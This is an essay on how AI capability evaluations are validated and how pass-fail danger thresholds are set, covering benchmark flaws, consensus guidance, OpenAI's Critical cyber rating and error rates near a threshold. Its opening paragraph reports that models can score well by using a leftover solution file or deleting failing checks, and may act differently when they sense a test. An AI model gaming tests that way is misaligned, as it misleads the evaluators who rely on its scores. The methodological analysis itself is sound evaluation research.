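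Much of the advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is practical. The network recommends that evaluators start with small runs to catch bugs, repeat each task, and keep complete logs. They should also read transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results, because a model can score well by finding a solution file left in the test environment or by deleting the checks it fails. If the model writes that it seems to be in a test, evaluators should report this, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

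*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance for evaluators who use existing benchmarks, so it doesn't explain how to build one. It also leaves out tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. The developer's 100 software tasks are outside its scope because they need an agent that can run code, although the Network thinks many of the guidance's practices also apply to agents.

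### What the guidance asks for on validity

On validity, the Network advises evaluators to justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications, explain the choice of tasks, compare the benchmark with similar ones, and discuss its limitations. Evaluators could do nearly all of this without collecting any data. The main exception is automatic scoring, which they should check against human judgments on a representative sample. This check is a real validation study of the scoring premise, though the Network does not specify how closely the automatic scores and human judgments must agree.

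European rules require more. The Network points out that the European Union's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result comes from the model's ability and not from a fault in the test. The requirement is only as useful as the available methods for demonstrating these qualities. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields that "may promote" them. That wording seems right to me for the time, because the suggestions are sensible but an evaluator could adopt them all without knowing whether a particular score supports a particular claim.

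NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which wrote the draft, lists among its open research questions how evaluators can ensure that their instruments are reliable and valid. It notes that claims about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measured.

In August 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative described a working group on biology evaluations whose work will include validation, because published tests vary in whether their tasks measure the intended capabilities (NTI, 2026). The group will not exchange benchmark content or evaluation data. This is a sensible precaution with dangerous biology, but it will make the work harder, since engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks.

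### What a survey of experts can settle

Another way to write a standard is to collect what experts already recommend. Reuel and colleagues started from 748 candidate papers and kept 52, published between 2020 and 2025, that proposed practices, frameworks or reporting standards for evaluating AI. Two reviewers independently extracted 730 recommendations and sorted them by type and purpose. They agreed closely, with scores of about 0.87 to 0.90 out of 1 for categories that allowed only one answer.

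That figure means the reviewers understood the recommendations in the same way, but it isn't evidence that the recommendations work. A practice could appear in 30 of the 52 papers because 30 teams had tested it, or because one team suggested it and the others copied it.

A related project, Evals-Consensus, then asked people directly. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces David Manheim, a co-author of *Evaluation Cards*, as the project's head of methodology. The project ran two rounds with 121 participants using the Delphi method, in which participants typically rate a list of proposals, see how the whole group rated them, and rate them again. It registered its protocol in advance, which makes it harder for organisers to change the definition of consensus after seeing the answers.

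The resulting guidance came out in June 2026 with a public statement of support from individuals and organisations. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, a newsletter by researchers in the field, it recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Laboratories, auditors, academics and public institutes agreed less on some steps, including piloting (running a small trial) and checking that everything is ready before the main test starts.

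Such splits matter because an overall majority can hide them. If consensus required 75% support and 20 of the 121 participants were auditors, a practice that every auditor rejected could still pass with 83% support if everyone else approved it. The auditors might be the only people who had tried to follow it under a deadline. A laboratory can pilot a test on its own model for weeks, whereas an outsider with four days might spend one of them on the pilot. The Network recommends small trial runs but does not say which steps evaluators should prioritize when they are short of time or money.

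The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* reported that the project invited people to volunteer, and people who volunteer to write standards probably think better of standards than those who don't. The survey is still useful evidence about which practices a broad group would accept, and a standard that nobody accepts is of little use. Some of the practices are also easy to justify without a vote. For example, tuning prompts on the reported tasks clearly inflates the score. But finding out whether evaluations that follow the guidance predict real performance better than evaluations that ignore it would require comparing the two.

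### What happens without a common protocol

Developers change how they run a benchmark from one release to the next, so two scores with the same label may come from different tests. Changing the number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose two models each complete 43 of 100 tasks on a single attempt. The first always completes the same 43 tasks and fails the rest, while the second has a 43% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If the developer now allows three attempts and counts a task as complete when any attempt succeeds, the first model still scores 43. The second fails a task only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.57³, or about 0.19, so it scores about 81.

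Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the same agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next under identical conditions. Agents also handled real technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A developer that rewrites its prompts between releases may therefore change the score without improving the model.

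Outsiders can seldom check reported evaluation results. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. It is often impossible to tell why, because so many settings are unreported.

One remedy is for all evaluators to use the same prompts and settings, but a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The Network's approach is to keep the scoring identical in every case and decide how far to standardise the rest according to the purpose of the test. For a danger threshold, it would make more sense to standardise the elicitation effort than the prompt itself, for instance by fixing the computing budget and the number of prompts tried.

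*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run the tests. Developers could also give them private evaluations, and the organisations would publish the results without revealing the tasks. Until such organisations exist, developers would agree on methods for running public benchmarks and sign a joint report that covers old models as well as current ones. Retesting the old models keeps a change of method from looking like progress.

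Shared code already provides a modest version of a common protocol. Inspect Evals is a public collection of benchmarks that run on Inspect, a widely used evaluation program. Its maintainers check that each benchmark gives results within 5% of published ones, often on a subset of the tasks to save money. This catches large mistakes, but small subsets make the check imprecise. Suppose the published score is 50%, the tolerance is five percentage points, and the maintainers run 100 tasks from a much larger benchmark. A perfectly faithful copy would fail about 27% of the time by chance, while a faulty copy that lowers the true score to 40% would pass about 18% of the time.

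The Network recommends something similar for checking whether a provider is serving a degraded version of a model. Evaluators compare the developer's published scores with their own early results, which may come from only two to five exploratory tasks. On five tasks, a model with a true score of 80% would get at least four right 74% of the time, and one degraded to 60% would still do so 34% of the time, so five tasks are enough to notice garbled output but not much else.

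Even a large and precise comparison would show only that the copy matches the original. If the original has broken tasks, a faithful copy has them too. Someone who repaired the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro might well change the scores by more than 5%, and the improved version would then fail the check unless the maintainers made an exception for it.

### How two laboratories can agree and both be wrong

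Suppose two laboratories independently test the developer's model under the same protocol, which allows one hour per task, and neither makes a mistake. One finds that the model completes 42 tasks and the other finds 44, so both conclude that it is below the threshold of 50. But many of the tasks need longer than an hour, and with enough time the model would complete 58.

A little algebra shows why the agreement is no help. Let *T* be the score that a sound test would give, *b* the error that comes from the shared protocol, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the errors that belong to each laboratory. Their scores are

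*X*₁ = *T* + *b* + *e*₁ and *X*₂ = *T* + *b* + *e*₂

and the difference between them is *e*₁ − *e*₂. The shared error *b* cancels out. Here *T* is 58, *b* is −15, and the laboratories' own errors are −1 and +1. The scores would be just as close if *b* were zero or −40. Adding more laboratories would average out their own errors and leave the average 15 points too low.

Something like this happened with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. The Princeton researchers wanted to know whether agents can tell which tasks they will get right. Some of the benchmark's answers were wrong, so an agent that confidently solved a task could look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks without the known errors, almost every agent's score for predicting its own success improved. Many laboratories could have run the original tasks carefully and agreed that the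 agents were worse at this than they really were, because finding the problem required examining the answers.

Agreement between laboratories rules out some mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a bug in one laboratory's code. It is stronger evidence when the laboratories use methods that differ in ways that might affect the results. If a third laboratory wrote its own tasks, allowed eight hours for each and also found that the model completed fewer than half, the time limit would be a much less likely explanation for the low scores. A common protocol removes this kind of variation, so laboratories have one fewer way to discover that the protocol is wrong.

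Experts who have read the same papers and used the same software may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption, and a second round of voting will not reveal it.

### Whether shared procedures have to come first

Defenders of procedure standards can reply that nobody can validate a test until people agree on what the test is. If the third laboratory had reported 60, the disagreement would have been hard to interpret, because its tasks, time limit and prompts all differed from those of the other two. A study of one set-up may also reveal little about another. For example, scores might predict maintainers' judgments when a model has one attempt but not when it has ten. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, makes a similar case for the Network's guidance, arguing that agreement among institutes should make evaluations easier to compare and so strengthen the science.

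This is a good argument for shared procedures, and large studies depend on them. Desai and colleagues could compare dozens of models because they ran the benchmarks themselves. If they had collected scores from developers' announcements, they could not have separated differences between models from differences in setup.

The lack of a shared way to validate tests is a weak reason to delay validation. METR asked maintainers to review code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's checks without waiting for the whole field to agree on a method. It needed one fixed set of tasks and one scoring program, which already existed. Many validation studies could start the same way, with a single test and a written protocol.

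Waiting also makes mistakes harder to correct. The longer people use a procedure, the more past results they lose the ability to compare with new ones if they change it. A regulator or a developer may also have written it into a rule by then. The Network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation and keeping the full logs, and both would make corrections easier. If the developer's checks turned out to reject good code, the developer could run corrected checks on the saved submissions and rescore its old models. It could not do this for the one-hour limit, because the logs don't show what a model would have done with more time. It would have to test the models again, if it still had them.

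## What a pass-fail threshold is and how one is chosen

Even if the developer repairs its checks, relaxes its time limit and shows that its test measures engineering skill well, it still has to justify a threshold of 50. The 100 tasks don't determine the score at which a model becomes dangerous, so somebody has to choose the threshold.

A threshold has four parts: a quantity, a value, a direction and a consequence. In the developer's case, the quantity is the number of tasks a model completes unaided, the value is 50, and the consequence is extra safeguards. The direction is the side of the value people want to be on. The developer's 50 is a danger level to stay under, unlike the pass mark in a driving test, which is a minimum to reach.

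When a high score means a model needs safeguards, the word "pass" is confusing, since a model that completes 60 tasks has done well on the test but doesn't qualify for release without them. This also changes which testing mistakes matter most. A good driver who fails from nerves can try again, but a capable model that scores too low because of a clumsy prompt is released without the safeguards it should have.

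Safety policies often need two thresholds, one for risk and one for protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an if-then rule in which a model that reaches the first must also meet the second. For instance, a model that completes 50 tasks might have to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in a second test. If the developer can't achieve that, it should pause development or release until it can.

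### What a threshold can measure

Thresholds differ in how directly they measure the harm people fear, and the most direct are set on harm itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition determines which dangers the policy covers, but developers have to decide whether to release a model before any such harm occurs.

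A threshold on risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Aircraft designers, for example, must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. AI developers have nothing as precise. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses the term "risk thresholds" and starts from outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. But an outcome without a probability doesn't fully specify a risk.

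Most frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

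A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development too.

The developer's 50 out of 100 is a threshold on a test score. Such thresholds are less common in published frameworks, though xAI had some for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when Jackson and colleagues compared the frameworks in January 2026.

Finally, a threshold can use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model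 is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Training compute is the easiest of the five quantities to use because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is also the least directly related to harm, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Quantities that are easier to measure generally need a longer argument to connect them to harm.

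### From a description to a number

In standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage and later compares the risks it finds with them, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. To arrive at 50 in advance, the developer has to make five choices:

1. The harm: criminals use the model to build attack software that does enormous damage.
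2. The route to that harm: criminals are short of skilled programmers, and a capable model would fill the gap. If they are really short of something else, the threshold is on the wrong ability.
3. The dangerous ability, in words: "can do a software engineer's work unaided".
4. The test: these 100 tasks, with these tools and this time limit.
5. The value: 50.

The fifth choice may be the least justified, even though it looks the most exact. One way to justify a value is to ask what success rate would be useful to a criminal. If the criminal can try again after a failure, a 20% success rate may be plenty, since it would take five attempts on average to get a working program. If one failed attempt would alert the victim, even 50% may be too unreliable to be useful. So the right value depends on facts about crime that software tests don't provide.

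Developers have published much more about the third choice than the fifth, and their descriptions differ. In Jackson and colleagues' comparison, Amazon's cyber threshold concerns help for a "moderately skilled" person, one of Microsoft's concerns help for a low-skilled person, and Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks. A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. Jackson and colleagues also found that the industry's thresholds typically aren't based on specific threat models, which are accounts of who would do what with the model.

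Some threshold descriptions contain numbers, but evaluators still have to choose a cutoff score for the test. The AI company Magic set a threshold at a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. To apply it, someone would have to know the cost without the model. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because the company would be well past the threshold by the time it had the data.

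The wording can have legal consequences. Under California's SB-53, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It will be hard to show that a developer broke a promise about "acceptable" risk.

### How OpenAI decided that a model was Critical

A developer can judge whether a model meets a threshold described in words without setting a number, as OpenAI did in its first Critical rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the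 model with stronger protections.

OpenAI weighed several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark about exploiting known flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

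This was better than relying on the 100%. But the first condition for a Critical rating refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described covered two. Someone had to judge that success on these two would carry over to many others. That judgment may well be right, since both are difficult targets, but an outsider can't tell how many would have been enough.

A fixed score would have removed this uncertainty, but the verdict would then have depended on which score OpenAI had picked. Irregular sorts the hacking challenges in its FrontierCyber suite into four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones. It would therefore have met a threshold of 25% on Hard challenges but not a threshold of one Elite challenge, though both would have sounded reasonable in advance.

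OpenAI's August announcement also shows that a threshold needs a rule about the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened security when it could no longer show that Astra was below the line, without waiting for proof that it was above. This rule matters for a score of 43 against a threshold of 50. METR's maintainers reviewed so few failures that the error rate could be high enough to put the corrected score at 54. A developer that requires proof of danger before it acts can release the model without the extra safeguards, while one that requires proof of safety can't. Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin for the related reason that dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

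Deciding what followed from the rating also required judgement. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described those safeguards in the same announcement that rated Astra Critical, and it was OpenAI that judged them sufficient. An internal group recommends safeguards for a model, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

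### How exam boards choose a pass mark

Exam boards have the same difficulty, since an exam for nurses or pilots has no natural pass mark either. They have developed documented methods for choosing one. The best known is named after the psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of people who know the profession first agrees on what a borderline candidate is like, someone just competent enough to pass. Each member then estimates, for every question, the chance that this candidate would get it right. The panel averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

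Suppose three judges are setting the pass mark for a five-question exam for software engineers:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.90 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.65 |

If *p*ᵢⱼ is judge *j*'s estimate for question *i* and there are *J* judges, the pass mark is

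Σᵢ (1/*J*) Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ

which here is 2.65 out of 5, or 53%. A borderline candidate would score 2.65 on average over many similar exams. Nobody can score 2.65 on this one, so the board has to round, and if it rounds up, candidates need three correct answers.

Judge A alone would have set the mark at 58% and Judge B at 50%, so another panel might easily have chosen a mark a few points higher or lower. Boards usually have the judges discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did on each question, and then revise. Professional standards for testing in the United States call for clear documentation of how and why a pass mark was chosen.

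In 1993 a panel of the US National Academy of Education argued that the method gives judges a nearly impossible task, because people are poor at estimating how an imagined person would do on a particular question. Other specialists defended it. Different methods can also produce different pass marks for the same exam, so none of them discovers a pre-existing correct mark. But anyone who thinks the mark is wrong can see who chose it, what they assumed and how far they disagreed, whereas the developer's 50 has no such record.

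### What a borderline model would be

The developer could have a panel of engineers and security experts go through the 100 tasks in the same way. It would first have to define the borderline case for them. In a licensing exam, this is a candidate who is barely good enough to practise, whereas here it would be the weakest model that needs the extra safeguards. An engineer can say what a barely competent engineer does, but the panel would also need to know how much engineering skill makes a criminal dangerous.

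Exam judges have usually taught or supervised people near the borderline, but nobody has the same experience with models, and what a panel learns from this year's models may not apply to next year's. The panel would also have to imagine the borderline model in a particular set-up.

The tasks that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for models. A judge who expects people to struggle with a task gives a model a low probability of solving it, but this only helps if the task is hard for models too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Irregular's Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so the labels were almost no help in predicting its results. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, but did better on Hard ones (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). The difference between Hard and Medium may be due to chance if each level has few challenges. Even so, a panel that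 relied on these labels to estimate a model's chances would have made poor estimates.

The contrasting-groups method, also from education, uses real candidates instead of imaginary ones. Judges use other evidence to sort the candidates into competent and not competent, and the board looks for the score that best separates the two groups. An evaluator could do this with models. For example, Sol, which OpenAI rated High, solved 17% of Irregular's Hard challenges, and Astra, which it rated Critical, solved 39%. A threshold anywhere from 18% to 39% would separate them. Testing ten models might narrow this range.

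This method seems more promising to me than asking a panel to picture a borderline model, but it needs separate evidence of which models are dangerous. If OpenAI rated its models partly on tests like Irregular's, the method would be circular. It also needs both dangerous and non-dangerous models, so it can't set a threshold before the first dangerous model exists, when a developer most wants one.

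### Whether one simulated network can support a Critical rating

Outside evidence can help test a company's ratings. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

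The results provide little evidence about the first condition for that rating, since one simulated company can't represent many real critical systems. But a model needs to meet only one of the conditions, and the test provides stronger evidence for some parts of the second than for others.

The evidence is strongest on the models' independence. The institute gave them only an objective, to take control of the network's research section. Unlike its earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate weak point for models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. This is good evidence that they can devise a novel strategy from a high-level goal, though the goal was narrow.

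The test is much weaker evidence that the models can carry out an attack from start to finish. Because of a setup error, they began with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though without login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute described this as "a position of assumed compromise". The models did not have to break in from outside, so their success doesn't show that they would have managed to.

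Whether the network was a "hardened target" depends on the definition. The institute built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was also small, with no cloud identity services or real users.

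Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI's wording does not mention active defenders, so their absence from the test doesn't rule out the rating, though it limits what the rating means for a company that has them.

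Repeating the test helps with only one of these doubts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network, with this starting point, is above about 78%. But these runs can't show how the model would do on another network.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for testing a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do, because refusals show little about capability. It also makes the results a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released product.

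The institute considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the models or a larger budget might have improved the results, but the findings are a floor only for the conditions tested. They don't show that the models would have succeeded from outside the network or against active defenders, which would have been harder.

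The test supports most of the second condition but leaves a gap in the evidence about the start of the attack. It would not establish a Critical rating by itself, but together with the flaws Astra found in OpenAI's own assessments, it makes the rating reasonable. It also easily meets the standard OpenAI used in August, when the company acted because it could not rule out a Critical rating.

The same runs could get a different verdict if the threshold were described differently. Meta's threshold, as Jackson and colleagues recorded it, involves compromising a "fully patched" corporate network quickly or for much less than criminals charge. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, which is presumably low enough, but the test network lacked the latest updates and so was not fully patched.

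By contrast, if the setup error gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same head start, its failures are stronger evidence of weakness than if it had started from outside. The institute plans to test future models from both starting positions, which would show whether they can do the part of the attack that the Astra models skipped.

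## Wrong verdicts and lost information around a fixed threshold

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is unlikely to be luck, at least on that one network. Luck could matter much more for a score of 43 against a threshold of 50, because another set of 100 tasks might have given 38 or 51. The developer has to decide about the safeguards without knowing what another set would have shown, but it can work out how often a score near the threshold leads to the wrong verdict, and how cautious to be as a result.

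### How often chance gives the wrong verdict

Suppose that the model would complete 55% of all software-engineering tasks like the developer's, so it really is above the threshold. The developer picks 100 such tasks at random, and the model's success on one has no bearing on its success on another. It will complete 55 on average, but some sets of tasks will happen to suit it and others won't. If *p* is the true success rate, the probability that the model completes exactly *k* of *n* tasks is

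P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 49 gives about 0.13, so the test produces a false clearance 13% of the time. A model with a true rate of 45% is below the threshold, but it reaches 50 about 18% of the time, which is a false alarm. (The two figures differ because a score of exactly 50 counts as reaching the threshold.)

The standard error, the typical size of these chance errors, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about five percentage points for 100 tasks. Halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, the model with a true rate of 45% causes a false alarm only about 2.5% of the time.

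Adding tasks to a test doesn't help when a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold. If both are 50%, the model scores below the threshold in 46% of tests with 100 tasks and 48% of tests with 400. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes the same problem in factories, where a company approves a production process if its estimated quality index reaches a set value. When the true index equals that value, the company approves the process about half the time.

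Developers release one improved model after another, so one is likely to land this close to the threshold. If each release raises the true rate by ten points, one of them has to land within five points of 50.

### Tasks that come in families

The calculation so far treats each task as a separate piece of evidence, which often overstates how much evidence there is. If five tasks come from the same project and the model can't get that project's software to run, it will fail all five.

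METR has to account for similarities between tasks when it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model has an even chance of completing. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR's suite has about 230 tasks from only about 80 families of similar tasks. METR therefore gives each task in a large family less weight. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly resamples whole families, as well as tasks and attempts.

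Suppose that the developer's 100 tasks form 20 families of five, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of the average score. For families of *m* tasks with correlation *ρ*, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

The 100 tasks are then worth about 33 independent ones, and the false clearance rate for the 55% model doubles to about a quarter. The approximate error rates for different models are:

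| True success rate | Possible error | 100 independent tasks | 400 independent tasks | 100 tasks in 20 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | False alarm | 3% | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 45% | False alarm | 18% | 2.5% | 30% |
| 50% | False clearance | 46% | 48% | 48% |
| 55% | False clearance | 13% | 2% | 26% |
| 60% | False clearance | 2% | under 0.1% | 11% |

A developer that wants a larger test should add families. Adding 15 tasks to each of its 20 existing families would produce 400 tasks equivalent to only 38 independent ones, compared with 133 if it reached the same total by writing 60 new families of five. These figures assume a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration; a developer would have to estimate the correlation from its own results.

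### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Two repeat runs gave the developer's model scores of 42 and 44. Both runs used the same 100 tasks, so the two-point difference doesn't reflect how much the score could change with a different 100 tasks.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be 43%, but they have different margins of error.

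Suppose that evaluators run each of *n* independent tasks *r* times. Let *B* be the variance between tasks, which is large when the model finds some easy and others impossible. Let *W* be the average variance between runs of the same task. The squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nr*)

generalized accuracy: *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nr*)

Extra runs shrink the terms with *W* in them, but only extra tasks shrink *B*/*n*.

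METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an idea of how large *B* can be. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, *B* is 1/6 and *W* is 1/12. With 100 such tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 for generalized accuracy. With six runs of each task, which is METR's practice, the standard error falls to 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 4.2 for generalized accuracy.

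This can change how people compare models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. When NIST tried this method on 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but relied on more assumptions.

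The method also shows where the variation comes from. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when repeating the same question, but their scores varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain relatively more by adding new questions to the table set and by repeating runs on the logic set.

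The developer's promise could refer to either kind of accuracy. Taken literally, it is about these 100 tasks, and scores of 42, 43 and 44 are clearly below 50. But the developer made it out of concern about engineering skill in general, and criminals will use the model for other tasks too. Even if every task is independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model's generalized accuracy runs from about 33% to 53%, which includes the threshold. NIST lets evaluators choose which kind to measure and asks only that they state their choice, but generalized accuracy better suits a threshold about danger.

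### Errors that more tasks cannot repair

Every calculation so far assumes that the model's success rate on the test is the rate the developer cares about. Suppose instead that a clumsy prompt lowers the 55% model's success rate to 45%. The developer then falsely clears the model 82% of the time with 100 tasks and 97.5% of the time with 400. Adding tasks makes the error more likely because the test results cluster more tightly around 45%.

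Low validity can also produce wrong verdicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research work on their own. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A test of 1,000 independent monitoring tasks would put their success rate between about 76% and 82%, well above a 50% threshold, while an equally large test of the coding tasks would put it far below. Neither test's margin of error would show that its tasks covered only one part of the job.

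Published margins of error can miss a large error that affects every result. METR usually estimates a task's length by paying people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in these times, and the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. But if the people METR hired were all too fast or all too slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

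METR's estimate of how quickly horizons are growing hardly changed in this analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the error cancels in comparisons between models, so the growth rate is still right. But the error still affects any comparison between a horizon and a fixed number of hours, so an evaluation can be good enough to track progress or rank models and still be a poor basis for a threshold. Differences between laboratories, or a developer's habit of reporting the best of several runs, would add errors that these margins leave out.

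### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Tests also stop being informative when models complete nearly everything in them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated.

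This can happen well below a perfect score, for instance at around 70 if 30 of the developer's 100 tasks have faulty checks.

A ceiling on task difficulty is most serious for higher thresholds. Suppose the developer also promises to keep a model off the market if it can do a month of engineering work unaided, but the hardest task in its test takes a person one day. A score of 100 out of 100 would give 95% confidence that the model completes more than 97% of tasks like those in the test. It would provide almost no evidence about a month's work, so the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed the second threshold.

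METR's measurements show how unstable results become near the top of a test. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. To locate that point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including plenty that the model fails. By January 2026, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged, there were relatively few of these left for the newest models. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

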